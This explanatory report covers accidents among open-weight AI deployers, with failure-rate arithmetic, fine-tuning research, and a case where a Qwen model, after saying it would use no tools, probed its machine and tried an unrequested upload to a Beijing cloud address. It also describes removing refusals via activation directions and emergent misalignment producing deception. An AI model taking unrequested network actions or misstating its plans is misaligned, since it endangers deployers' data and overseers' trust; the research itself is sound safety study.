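# Accidents and Coordination Failures Among Many Independent Deployers of Open-Weight AI Models

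## Open-weight models, the people who run them, and unintended failures

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, alter them and run the model without asking the developer. Thousands of companies, public bodies, researchers and hobbyists now do so, and they can cause harm by accident. For example, a small firm might weaken a model's safety training without noticing when it adapts the model to its own paperwork, or an AI assistant with access to a company's files might delete the wrong folder. No single company oversees all these systems, so nobody can notice every such failure or correct it everywhere at once.

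A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights little by little until the output improves. Safety training adjusts the same weights so that the model refuses harmful requests and stays within its instructions. Anyone who has the weights can keep adjusting them, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this takes little money or effort. It adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards this way, and that standard tests often miss the change.

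People loosely call these models "open source". Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, but most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data. Mozilla, an advocate of open AI, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A deployer, meaning any person or organisation that runs a model, therefore gets a finished model and has to test it to find out what it will do.

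### From the developer to the deployer's agent

Alibaba, a Chinese company, releases models in its Qwen family by the usual route. It trains and tests a model, then uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The site grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026). Alibaba decides everything about the model until the upload. Afterwards, it can do little more than publish a better version or warn people about a fault.

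Hugging Face can see that someone has requested the file, but not what that person does with it. It can also take down the model's page. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, removal makes copies harder to find but cannot reverse the release.

Many people then run a derivative of the model made by volunteers or small companies. Some of these intermediaries quantize the model, storing each weight less precisely so that it fits on a cheaper machine. Others fine-tune it, training it further on a small dataset for a particular task. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and described these intermediaries as a new layer between developers and users. Among models from the last year of the data, one such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%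 of downloads, while DeepSeek, the leading original developer, had 9.6%. An intermediary can change anything in the model, including its refusals, and Alibaba may never learn that the derivative exists.

Serving software comes next. It loads the weights onto a processor, accepts prompts and returns the model's text. Whoever operates it can read every prompt and answer, keep logs, add a filter that blocks dangerous output, or switch the software off. Alibaba could publish its own filter with the weights, but anyone with access to the model can trivially disable it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

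Finally, the deployer may turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can run code or send email over many steps without a person typing each instruction. The program that makes the connection, called the harness, controls what the agent can see, remember and do. Mozilla argues that changing the harness can affect performance more than switching to another model. The deployer sets the agent's permissions, and on a private machine nobody else may be able to watch it work. The deployer may not watch closely either. Mozilla reports that, for AI agents in general, users approve requests by default up to 93% of the time.

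An open-source agent program does not have to use an open-weight model. A programmer can download the program's code for free and connect it to a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, which still runs on servers that Anthropic controls. Most combinations of program and model are possible. The code editors VS Code and Cursor support both open and closed models, according to Hugging Face, and Databricks, a data-software company, tests open-weight models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. If an open-source agent wipes a disk while a closed model is choosing its commands, the case is good evidence about careless permissions but not about lost oversight, because the model's provider could still have seen the traffic and cut it off.

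### Hosted and self-run models

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets customers send prompts over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, notes that such a provider can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The provider cannot do any of this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

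Suppose users discover that a model tends to delete files when a folder has an unusual name. The provider of a hosted model can fix it once, and every customer gets the fix with their next request. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version. Each deployer then has to hear about it, download it, check that it still works for their purpose and install it, and makers of derivative models first have to redo their modifications on the new version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same comparison, noting that businesses that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws and that the developer cannot guarantee they will adopt an update.

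Developers have some indirect ways of learning what happens to their models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they watch for abuse on comparable hosted systems, examine publicly posted derivatives, and share incident reports. It also describes watermarks and fingerprints, hidden signals that help to trace a text or a derivative back to its source, but these are harder to maintain once other people can alter the weights. All these methods work better for what is public, and most would miss a derivative malfunctioning on a hospital's private server.

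In a common arrangement between these two, a company other than the developer hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it. That company can monitor its customers and withdraw its service, but a customer who dislikes the supervision can move to another host or download the weights.

Running a model oneself has safety advantages too. Private data can stay on the deployer's machines, outsiders can audit the model, and no provider can change or withdraw it without notice. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. Open weights can also help after an accident. In the summer of 2026, an experimental closed model from OpenAI broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach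 to AI safety* that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model.

### How many people run them

Most current figures come from companies that pass customers' requests on to models, and they show a steep rise in 2026. These companies count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Mozilla published that ranking, and Hall cited it in Scientific American in September in arguing that safeguards under developers' control have limits. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens across open and closed models in the week to 22 November, up from 7.18 trillion in a week a year earlier, according to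 Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week*.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a similar gateway. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the open-weight share of tokens there rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, yet these models took only 14% of customers' spending. Their average price per token was therefore about an eighth of the closed models'. Spending thus understates how often open-weight models run, which is the relevant measure for accidents. Blake (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that the share among the larger businesses that use Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

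Other measures are much lower. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' payments for AI. In July, 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI were paying for the kind of platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January, and Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that large companies were experimenting with such models but rarely using them at scale. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of programmers used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Most likely, a minority of businesses, many of them drawn by the price, send open-weight models a very large volume of work.

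None of the traffic figures covers self-run models, so they miss the deployments with the least outside oversight. OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run on their own premises, and Databricks computes its open-weight share only from models it hosts. Downloads are the obvious substitute, but an imperfect one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year before. A company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one to the count, while automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues mention an old, little-used model that the serving program vLLM downloads during its routine tests.

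Nobody can give even a rough number of deployers, though the direction of change is clear enough. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". In a September survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of responding enterprises did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight.

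### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguished three ways AI can lead to harm. Misuse occurs when a person uses a system unethically, for instance by making a fake video to disrupt politics. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a state with purely defensive aims would face pressure to escalate early in a crisis, although every AI system involved might have worked as its designers intended.

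Apparent accidents can also have structural causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering closing the unit.

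People disagree about whether to call that an accident. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Another, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage fits open-weight models better. So many people handle a model between the developer and the final agent that carelessness by one of them will contribute to many failures, and a definition that excluded carelessness would miss much of the problem. On this wider definition, an accident is any harm that no developer, deployer or user intended.

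A coordination failure is a bad joint outcome of separate decisions. For example, if two companies' AI purchasing agents want the same scarce part and each has instructions to outbid any rival, they will follow those instructions and drive the price to an absurd level. Deployers can also fail to coordinate. They would all gain if everyone tested models thoroughly and reported the faults, but each does too little because it would pay for its own testing and get only part of the benefit. A spending limit would stop the bidding war but would not fix the lack of testing. That problem is structural, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that with structural problems, changing one party's behaviour may leave the risk about the same.

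### Diffusion or capability

The diffusion hypothesis is that unintended harm of this kind grows mainly with the number of deployers and how much they use their models. Arnold and Toner (2021) gave an early version in *AI Accidents*, arguing that because machine learning is fragile, accidents will do more harm as it becomes part of cars, hospitals, power plants and financial markets. The capability hypothesis is that harm grows mainly with the capability of the best models, because people trust more capable agents with longer tasks and wider permissions, and these agents can do more damage when they fail. Özcan and colleagues lean this way when they tie the risks of open release primarily to growing capabilities, although they are thinking more of misuse than of accidents.

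A simple product helps to locate the disagreement:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of an accident per run × average damage per accident

Under the diffusion hypothesis, most of the growth comes from the number of runs, while under the capability hypothesis, most of it comes from the damage per accident and perhaps from the chance of an accident per run, though a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes.

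Whether capability or diffusion drives accidents matters for policy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes withholding the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones, from public release and leaving less capable models open. That rule makes sense as a way to prevent accidents if capability drives them. If diffusion does, most of the harm will come from ordinary models doing office work, and the rule will do little to prevent it.

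The two explanations are hard to separate because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so capability and use have risen together. An older open-weight model allows a cleaner test, since its weights stay the same while more people run it. The test would need counts of accidents and runs, and nobody has either count for self-run models.

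## How rare failures add up across many deployments

Even without counts of accidents and runs, simple arithmetic shows what happens to a rare fault as more people run the model that has it. Suppose the fault appears with probability p each time the model runs, and the model runs n times. The expected number of failures is

n × p

Here n is the exposure, the total number of runs in which the failure could occur, summed over all deployers.

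The chance of seeing at least one failure takes another step. A single run goes well with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in a thousand runs on average, someone who runs the model ten times has about a 1% chance of encountering it. The chance rises to 63% after a thousand runs and to nearly 100% after ten thousand.

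### The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next upload

*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026 by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a fault of this kind. Cohere found it in a laboratory test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in August. The test came from CTI-REALM, Microsoft's set of security analyst tasks for AI agents. Cohere asked the model to write a rule to detect when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer command, and then runs it.

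According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model stated in the reasoning it writes before answering that it would use no tools. Just after that, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, though nobody had asked for an upload.

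The test machine had no internet connection, so the upload failed. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one prompt can give a good result thousands of times and a bad one once. Across its tests, Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, where a call is a single step in an agent's work.

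Cohere could not tell whether someone had built the behaviour in or the model had picked it up by chance in training. Outside researchers mostly favour chance. In Franzen's *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (2026), Adam Karvonen of the research group Truthful AI called the report overblown and guessed that the behaviour was a "training artifact", pointing out that the task was about curl and that the model had, on a rare occasion, issued a curl command. Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes how such a habit could arise. Developers train agents on simulated machines, and if Alibaba's simulated machines kept files in Alibaba's own cloud, the model may have learned to put files there and now occasionally do so when running on other machines. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits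 in training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

Franzen notes that the model's rule was supposed to catch a download, but the model attempted an upload. This fits less well with some critics' view that the model was just trying out commands to test its rule. Franzen also looked up the storage address and got a reply saying it did not exist. The address may have existed when Cohere ran the test, but the reply makes a working espionage channel less likely.

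Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the story broke, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the story. It sells its own models to businesses and governments, competes with Alibaba for customers, and used the same post to promote its products and to ask governments whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models on their own computers. It published no comparable results for its own or other companies' models, so we can't tell whether Qwen does this more than its rivals. Cohere did release the record of the incident and a script for repeating its follow-up tests. Bot Mutiny mentions an early sceptic who reviewed this material and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but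 none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. If the training explanation is right, as seems likely, the upload was a potential accident, whereas it would be misuse if someone at Alibaba had planned it.

### From one deployer to ten thousand

Suppose that the true rate is exactly one in 100,000, the highest rate consistent with Cohere's figure, and that a company's agents make 1,000 calls a day. The company should expect one attempted upload every 100 days. If 10,000 companies use the model in the same way, they make 10 million calls a day in total and should expect about 100 attempted uploads every day. All the usage figures are invented.

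| Companies | Calls a day | Expected attempts a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 100 | practically 100% |

Cohere made a similar calculation for a single large service and found that 10 million agent steps a week could include up to 100 attempts.

This is the diffusion hypothesis in its simplest form. The model in the last row is no worse than the model in the first, and each company still has one attempt in 100 days, but the total is 10,000 times larger. Hugging Face had recorded more than three million downloads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by late October, according to Cornelißen, though downloads are only a rough guide to use.

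Developers can offset growth in usage by making models more reliable, but they would have to do so quickly. OpenRouter's total traffic grew about 29-fold in the year to November 2026, so the failure rate per token would have had to fall by about 97% to keep the number of failures there level.

### From test runs to ordinary use

Cohere's rate is an average over the tasks in its tests, and few companies mainly write rules to detect malware. If the fault appeared only in work with network commands, and one test call in 100 involved such work, an overall rate of one in 100,000 would mean a rate of one in 1,000 within that work. A company that made 1,000 calls a day, all for network scripts, would see about one attempt a day on average, while a company that used the model only to summarise invoices would never see one. Cornelißen points out that the model cannot upload anything without access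 to a command line and a network, so a person who runs it as a plain chatbot has even less to worry about.

Cohere's follow-up experiments show how strongly the preceding text can affect a model's output. The researchers gave the model the beginning of its own earlier record and an unfinished network command, then had it complete the line hundreds of times. Constantin reports that when they added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour. They are right that these percentages cannot serve as p, because the researchers had already taken the model most of the way to a network request and did not run the commands it wrote. But if one added option can multiply the rate by more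 than twenty, the rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another.

Chance also makes the estimated rate of such a rare fault uncertain. Cornelißen notes that Cohere published the record of only one incident. If a tester sees one failure in 100,000 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4 million to about one in 18,000. For the 10,000 imaginary companies, that range means about 3 to about 560 expected attempts a day.

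Deployers may raise or lower a model's failure rate by compressing or fine-tuning it, or by giving it different tools or standing instructions. The expected total number of failures is each deployer's number of runs multiplied by that deployer's failure rate, summed over all deployers. This holds even if the runs are not independent. The formula for the chance of at least one failure does require independence, and it overstates that chance when failures come in clusters.

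### What a deployer can learn from its own tests

Suppose a careful company tests the model on 1,000 calls before deploying it. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 calls, the company has about a 1% chance of seeing it, so about 99 in 100 such companies will see nothing wrong and go ahead.

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much comfort to take from a clean test. If a tester sees zero failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. To derive it, look for the highest p at which a completely clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

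(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

For the careful company, 3/n is 3 in 1,000. A fault at that rate could go undetected in the test and still appear about three times a day at 1,000 calls a day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean calls, or 300 days of its normal traffic, and the test calls would have to resemble its normal work. Few companies would pay for that, and Alibaba would probably release another model before they finished.

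A company that does encounter the fault may still learn little from it. An engineer who sees one strange command might run the prompt again, get a good answer and blame a misconfigured machine. Many companies would not notice the command at all. Cohere had a sandbox that blocked the upload and a record of what the model had tried to do. On a laptop with ordinary internet access and no such record, the request would have gone out unnoticed.

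If 10,000 companies each ran the 1,000-call test, about 100 of them would see an attempted upload, nearly all of them just once. Anyone who read all 100 reports would quickly notice that they involved the same model and the same cloud service. The provider of a hosted model can find such a pattern in its own logs. When deployers run the model themselves, someone has to collect reports from each of them, and they have little reason to send any.

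The collector also needs to know how many calls the companies made. A hundred reports from 10 million calls is a rate of one in 100,000, but a hundred reports from 1 million calls is a rate ten times as high. Without the number of calls, a popular model that rarely fails can look worse than a little-used model that fails often.

### Many separate harms

The hundred attempts a day in the example would not all cause serious harm. In the actual case, the model tried to send a meaningless test string, with none of the information it had gathered about the machine. If one attempt in a thousand carried something confidential and got through, the 10,000 companies would together suffer one leak every ten days on average. Each leak would be bad for the company concerned, but the other 9,999 could carry on as usual.

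Independent failures also add up to a steady total. If 100 failures are expected per day, the actual number would fall between 80 and 120 on about 19 days out of 20 and would almost never reach 200. Companies can plan for losses this predictable, and insurers can price them.

A catastrophe requires more than a large number of failures. One possibility is that a single failure is severe enough to be catastrophic by itself. Greater exposure makes severe failures more frequent, along with trivial ones. A hundred failures a day make 36,500 a year, so if one failure in a million hit a system where it could do enormous damage, that would happen about once every 27 years. But someone would first have to trust an agent with such a system, so this route to catastrophe depends on how capable agents are as well as how widely they are used.

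Otherwise, the failures have to be connected, either because they share a cause or because one system's failure spreads to others. Suppose all 10,000 companies' systems failed together on one day in every hundred. The average would still be 100 failures a day, but all 10,000 companies would need help at once.

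## How fine-tuning weakens safety training by accident

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own letters to patients. The letters contain nothing harmful, and the model gets better at writing them, but it may also start to answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse.

Qi and colleagues first reported this effect in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers train on its servers. Ten harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Both models also complied with more harmful requests after training on popular harmless datasets such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, though the increase was smaller. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified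 Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

### From harmless data to lost refusals

Refusals leave a measurable trace inside a model. The model passes each prompt through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the trace, researchers average the activations over many prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it answers, and subtract:

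r = average(refused) − average(answered)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Models usually refuse a prompt whose activations lie far along r, and many stop refusing if researchers delete the activations' component along r.

Recognising a harmful request seems to be a separate ability from refusing it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six open-weight models on harmful examples to remove their refusals. Afterwards, a simple classifier could still largely tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the models' activations. Such a classifier worked almost as well on three models that had never had safety training. The ability to recognise harm therefore probably comes from the original training on text, and safety training connects it to refusal. Fine-tuning can break that connection without removing the ability to recognise harm.

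*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports a similar pattern after harmless training of open-weight models that take spoken prompts. In the two models examined, the signal along r faded in the later layers. One of them had answered only one of 520 harmful test prompts before training, so only one answered prompt was available for calculating its r. The stronger evidence is that adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests restored most of the refusals, which would be hard to explain if the models could no longer recognise harm.

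Fine-tuning cuts the connection through thousands of small corrections to the weights, each of which makes the desired answer to an example slightly more likely. The clinic's letters contain no harmful requests, so no correction rewards a refusal. If a change that improves the letters also weakens refusals, nothing in the training prevents it. Seth and colleagues describe a common version of this explanation, in which safety training occupies a small part of the space of possible weight changes and task training overwrites it. They add that other researchers dispute this version because they could not separate the changes that make a model safe from those that make it capable.

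Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights while harmless fine-tuning was under way. They first trained a copy of the model on unsafe answers and subtracted the original weights, which gave them a "danger direction", d. They then measured how far along d the weights had moved:

drift after t steps = (θ_t − θ_0) · d

Here θ_0 is all the weights at the start, θ_t is the same weights after t training steps, and d has length one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another set of harmless instructions and answers. As the drift rose from 0 to about 6, the model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed, but the score fell below 1. A deployer who tested the model early would have found little wrong with it. The final score was also lower with more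 training data, at 3.8 after 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after 50,000.

The label "danger direction" may be too strong. The researchers confirmed that moving a model's weights along d makes it less safe. But they obtained d by training a model to answer questions, which harmless fine-tuning also does, so part of the drift may reflect only that shared training.

### Ordinary data and selected data

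Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can do anything from no damage to a great deal of damage to a model's safety training. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models for one pass over each of up to five datasets, and measured how often the models refused harmful prompts from seven tests. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the model refused less often than before. The table gives the original refusal rate and the change in percentage points.

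| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code barely changed Qwen3-4B but removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals. A deployer therefore can't judge the damage from the topic of the data and has to test the fine-tuned model.

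Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results for ordinary data in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained three open-weight models on 1,000 Alpaca examples and had an AI judge rate the answers to harmful prompts from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full assistance. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.13. They then trained the models on harmless requests that the models had at first tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. The averages rose to between 2.08 and 2.82, although Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful text, had flagged none of the examples. Training on openly harmful data gave averages of about 4.6 to 4.7.

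Their explanation is that each such example trains the model to answer instead of refusing, and the model may then answer harmful requests too. This happens less when a superficial feature marks the odd examples, because the model can learn to ignore that feature and keep refusing elsewhere.

A deployer could assemble data like this innocently. Staff at a poison-control centre ask many alarming questions for good reasons, and if their model keeps refusing, the obvious fix is to train it on those questions with the correct answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues used artificial examples, so we can only guess at the effect of real records. Their results also suggest that a few such records would do little damage, since most of the damage appeared when more than 70% of the training examples were of this kind.

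Other researchers have looked for the most damaging examples within existing harmless datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored each example by how much further its correction moved the weights along the danger direction than along a corresponding safety direction. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, from riskiest to safest. In that order, the copies gave unsafe answers to 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the test questions.

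Roh and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Kimi-Audio on different parts of a harmless question-and-answer dataset. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the AdvBench requests. The rate was 5.4% after training on a random quarter of the dataset, and 87.1% after training on the quarter whose wording was closest to harmful prompts. Random samples were not reliably safe either. Training on a random half lowered the rate to 2.9%, but training on a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%.

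Tests on datasets selected to weaken safety training are stress tests, and few deployers will happen to train on only the worst quarter of their data. Results from random samples and ordinary datasets are better evidence about accidents. Those results still depend heavily on the model and the sample, so among thousands of deployers who each train on their own records, some will weaken their model's safety training by accident.

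### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, and several open-weight models to write code with security holes and not mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, deceived people and declared that AI should enslave humans. Roh and colleagues cite rates of up to 50% for such behaviour.

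Emergent misalignment is more relevant to accidents than lost refusals are, because the user doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. A software company might conceivably cause it by training a model on years of its own careless code. But the context of the flawed examples seems to matter. Betley and colleagues no longer saw the wider misbehaviour when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flaws in careless company code aren't deliberately hidden either, so the effect there could be much weaker. Even the badly affected models behaved normally some of the time.

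Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) using open-weight models with as few as half a billion weights, so it is not limited to large closed models. It may also be reversible. Roh and colleagues mention research that traced the effect to internal features associated with a misaligned character and found that harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals in other models, could suppress those features.

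### Families of derivative models

Anyone can fine-tune a derivative model again, and many people do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked derivatives to their parents. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 147 members in five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of those eighteen had descendants of their own.

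The maker of a model can describe its training, tests and risks on a page called a model card, but only 67% of the models had one, and half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. The cards tended to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also had more similar records than a parent and its child, which suggests that makers tend to change the same things. Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models rather than their weights, so they couldn't measure how behaviour changed from one generation to the next.

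Information about training data has also become scarcer. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. If the second model in a family stops refusing harmful requests, the developer who builds the third from it may have no way of knowing, and every later descendant starts from the damaged weights.

Even a detailed model card may not help much. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight well-documented public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four such derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B. Neither the task nor the safety notes on a card reliably predicted how the model scored. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, the Llama group averaged 50.9, against 55.8 for Meta's safety-trained original. The Qwen derivatives averaged 64.7, slightly above their original's 64.0.

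Individual models varied widely around these averages. One Llama derivative scored 14 points below the original and another scored 6 points above it. The Llama group included Meta's base model, which had not yet been instruction-trained, and a derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. Without those two, the average drop shrinks from 4.9 points to about 3.3. The model with its refusals removed scored only 1.9 points below the original, which casts some doubt on how well the scale detects lost refusals. Han and Takahashi used three AI models as judges, and all three agreed on just 22% of the items.

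In both families, scores for general knowledge and reasoning also fell by more than nine points on average, and the Qwen derivatives wrongly refused many more harmless requests. A clinic that uses its model only to write letters would probably suffer more from these faults than from the model's failure to refuse harmful requests. However, the Llama original scored only 16.9 out of 100 for general ability, so for that family the test is weak evidence of how much ability fine-tuning destroyed.

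### Problems with the measurements

A model that has lost the ability to answer properly can look like one that has become dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. One training set, ARC, consisted of school science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, a version of Qwen3-4B often answered harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. The version that did best at science had a measured harm rate of 49%, up from 27% before training. Much of that rise probably came from broken answers, since a single letter wouldn't help anyone planning harm.

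A model can also give a harmless answer without refusing, for example by responding to a dangerous question with a warning and some safe general information. When Lee and colleagues compared a test for explicit refusals with Llama Guard's safety ratings, the results differed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of those cases, the test found no refusal but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. Researchers who count only refusals would record these answers as a loss of safety.

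The choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths and found it safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Seth and colleagues found that a medical version of the same model refused 80% of the prompts in one test and 22% in another.

Researchers also disagree about how longer training affects safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers usually became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and rarer after that. After five passes, both models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw safety decline over ten passes. The two groups used different settings and measures, and nobody has yet explained the recovery.

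Most of these models have between 1 and 8 billion weights. People can fine-tune models of that size on modest hardware, so the results are relevant to many small deployers. The leading open-weight models are far larger, however, and size may offer some protection. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained larger Qwen models on the riskiest group of Dolly examples, a model with 14 billion weights gave unsafe answers 55% of the time and one with 32 billion did so 29% of the time. But the risk scores in both cases came from the smaller Qwen3-8B, and they may have been less accurate for the largest model.

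### From refusals to accidents

Lost refusals matter mostly for misuse, since they have no effect until someone makes a harmful request. For accidents, it matters more whether an agent still asks before deleting a folder, keeps to its spending limit and reports its own mistakes. None of these fine-tuning studies reports testing these behaviors. The closest are two of Han and Takahashi's tests, one of hidden instructions meant to hijack the model and one of risky computer code. However, their main results average these with tests of openly harmful requests.

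The same mechanism could plausibly make agents less cautious. Suppose a company trains an agent on records of finished jobs and, to save space, leaves out every message in which an employee checked with a manager. Each example then trains the agent to carry on without asking. But caution may depend on different weights than refusals do, and records that include many such messages might make an agent more careful. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by giving an agent the same thousand tasks, each with one irreversible step, before and after ordinary fine-tuning and counting how often it asked before taking that step.

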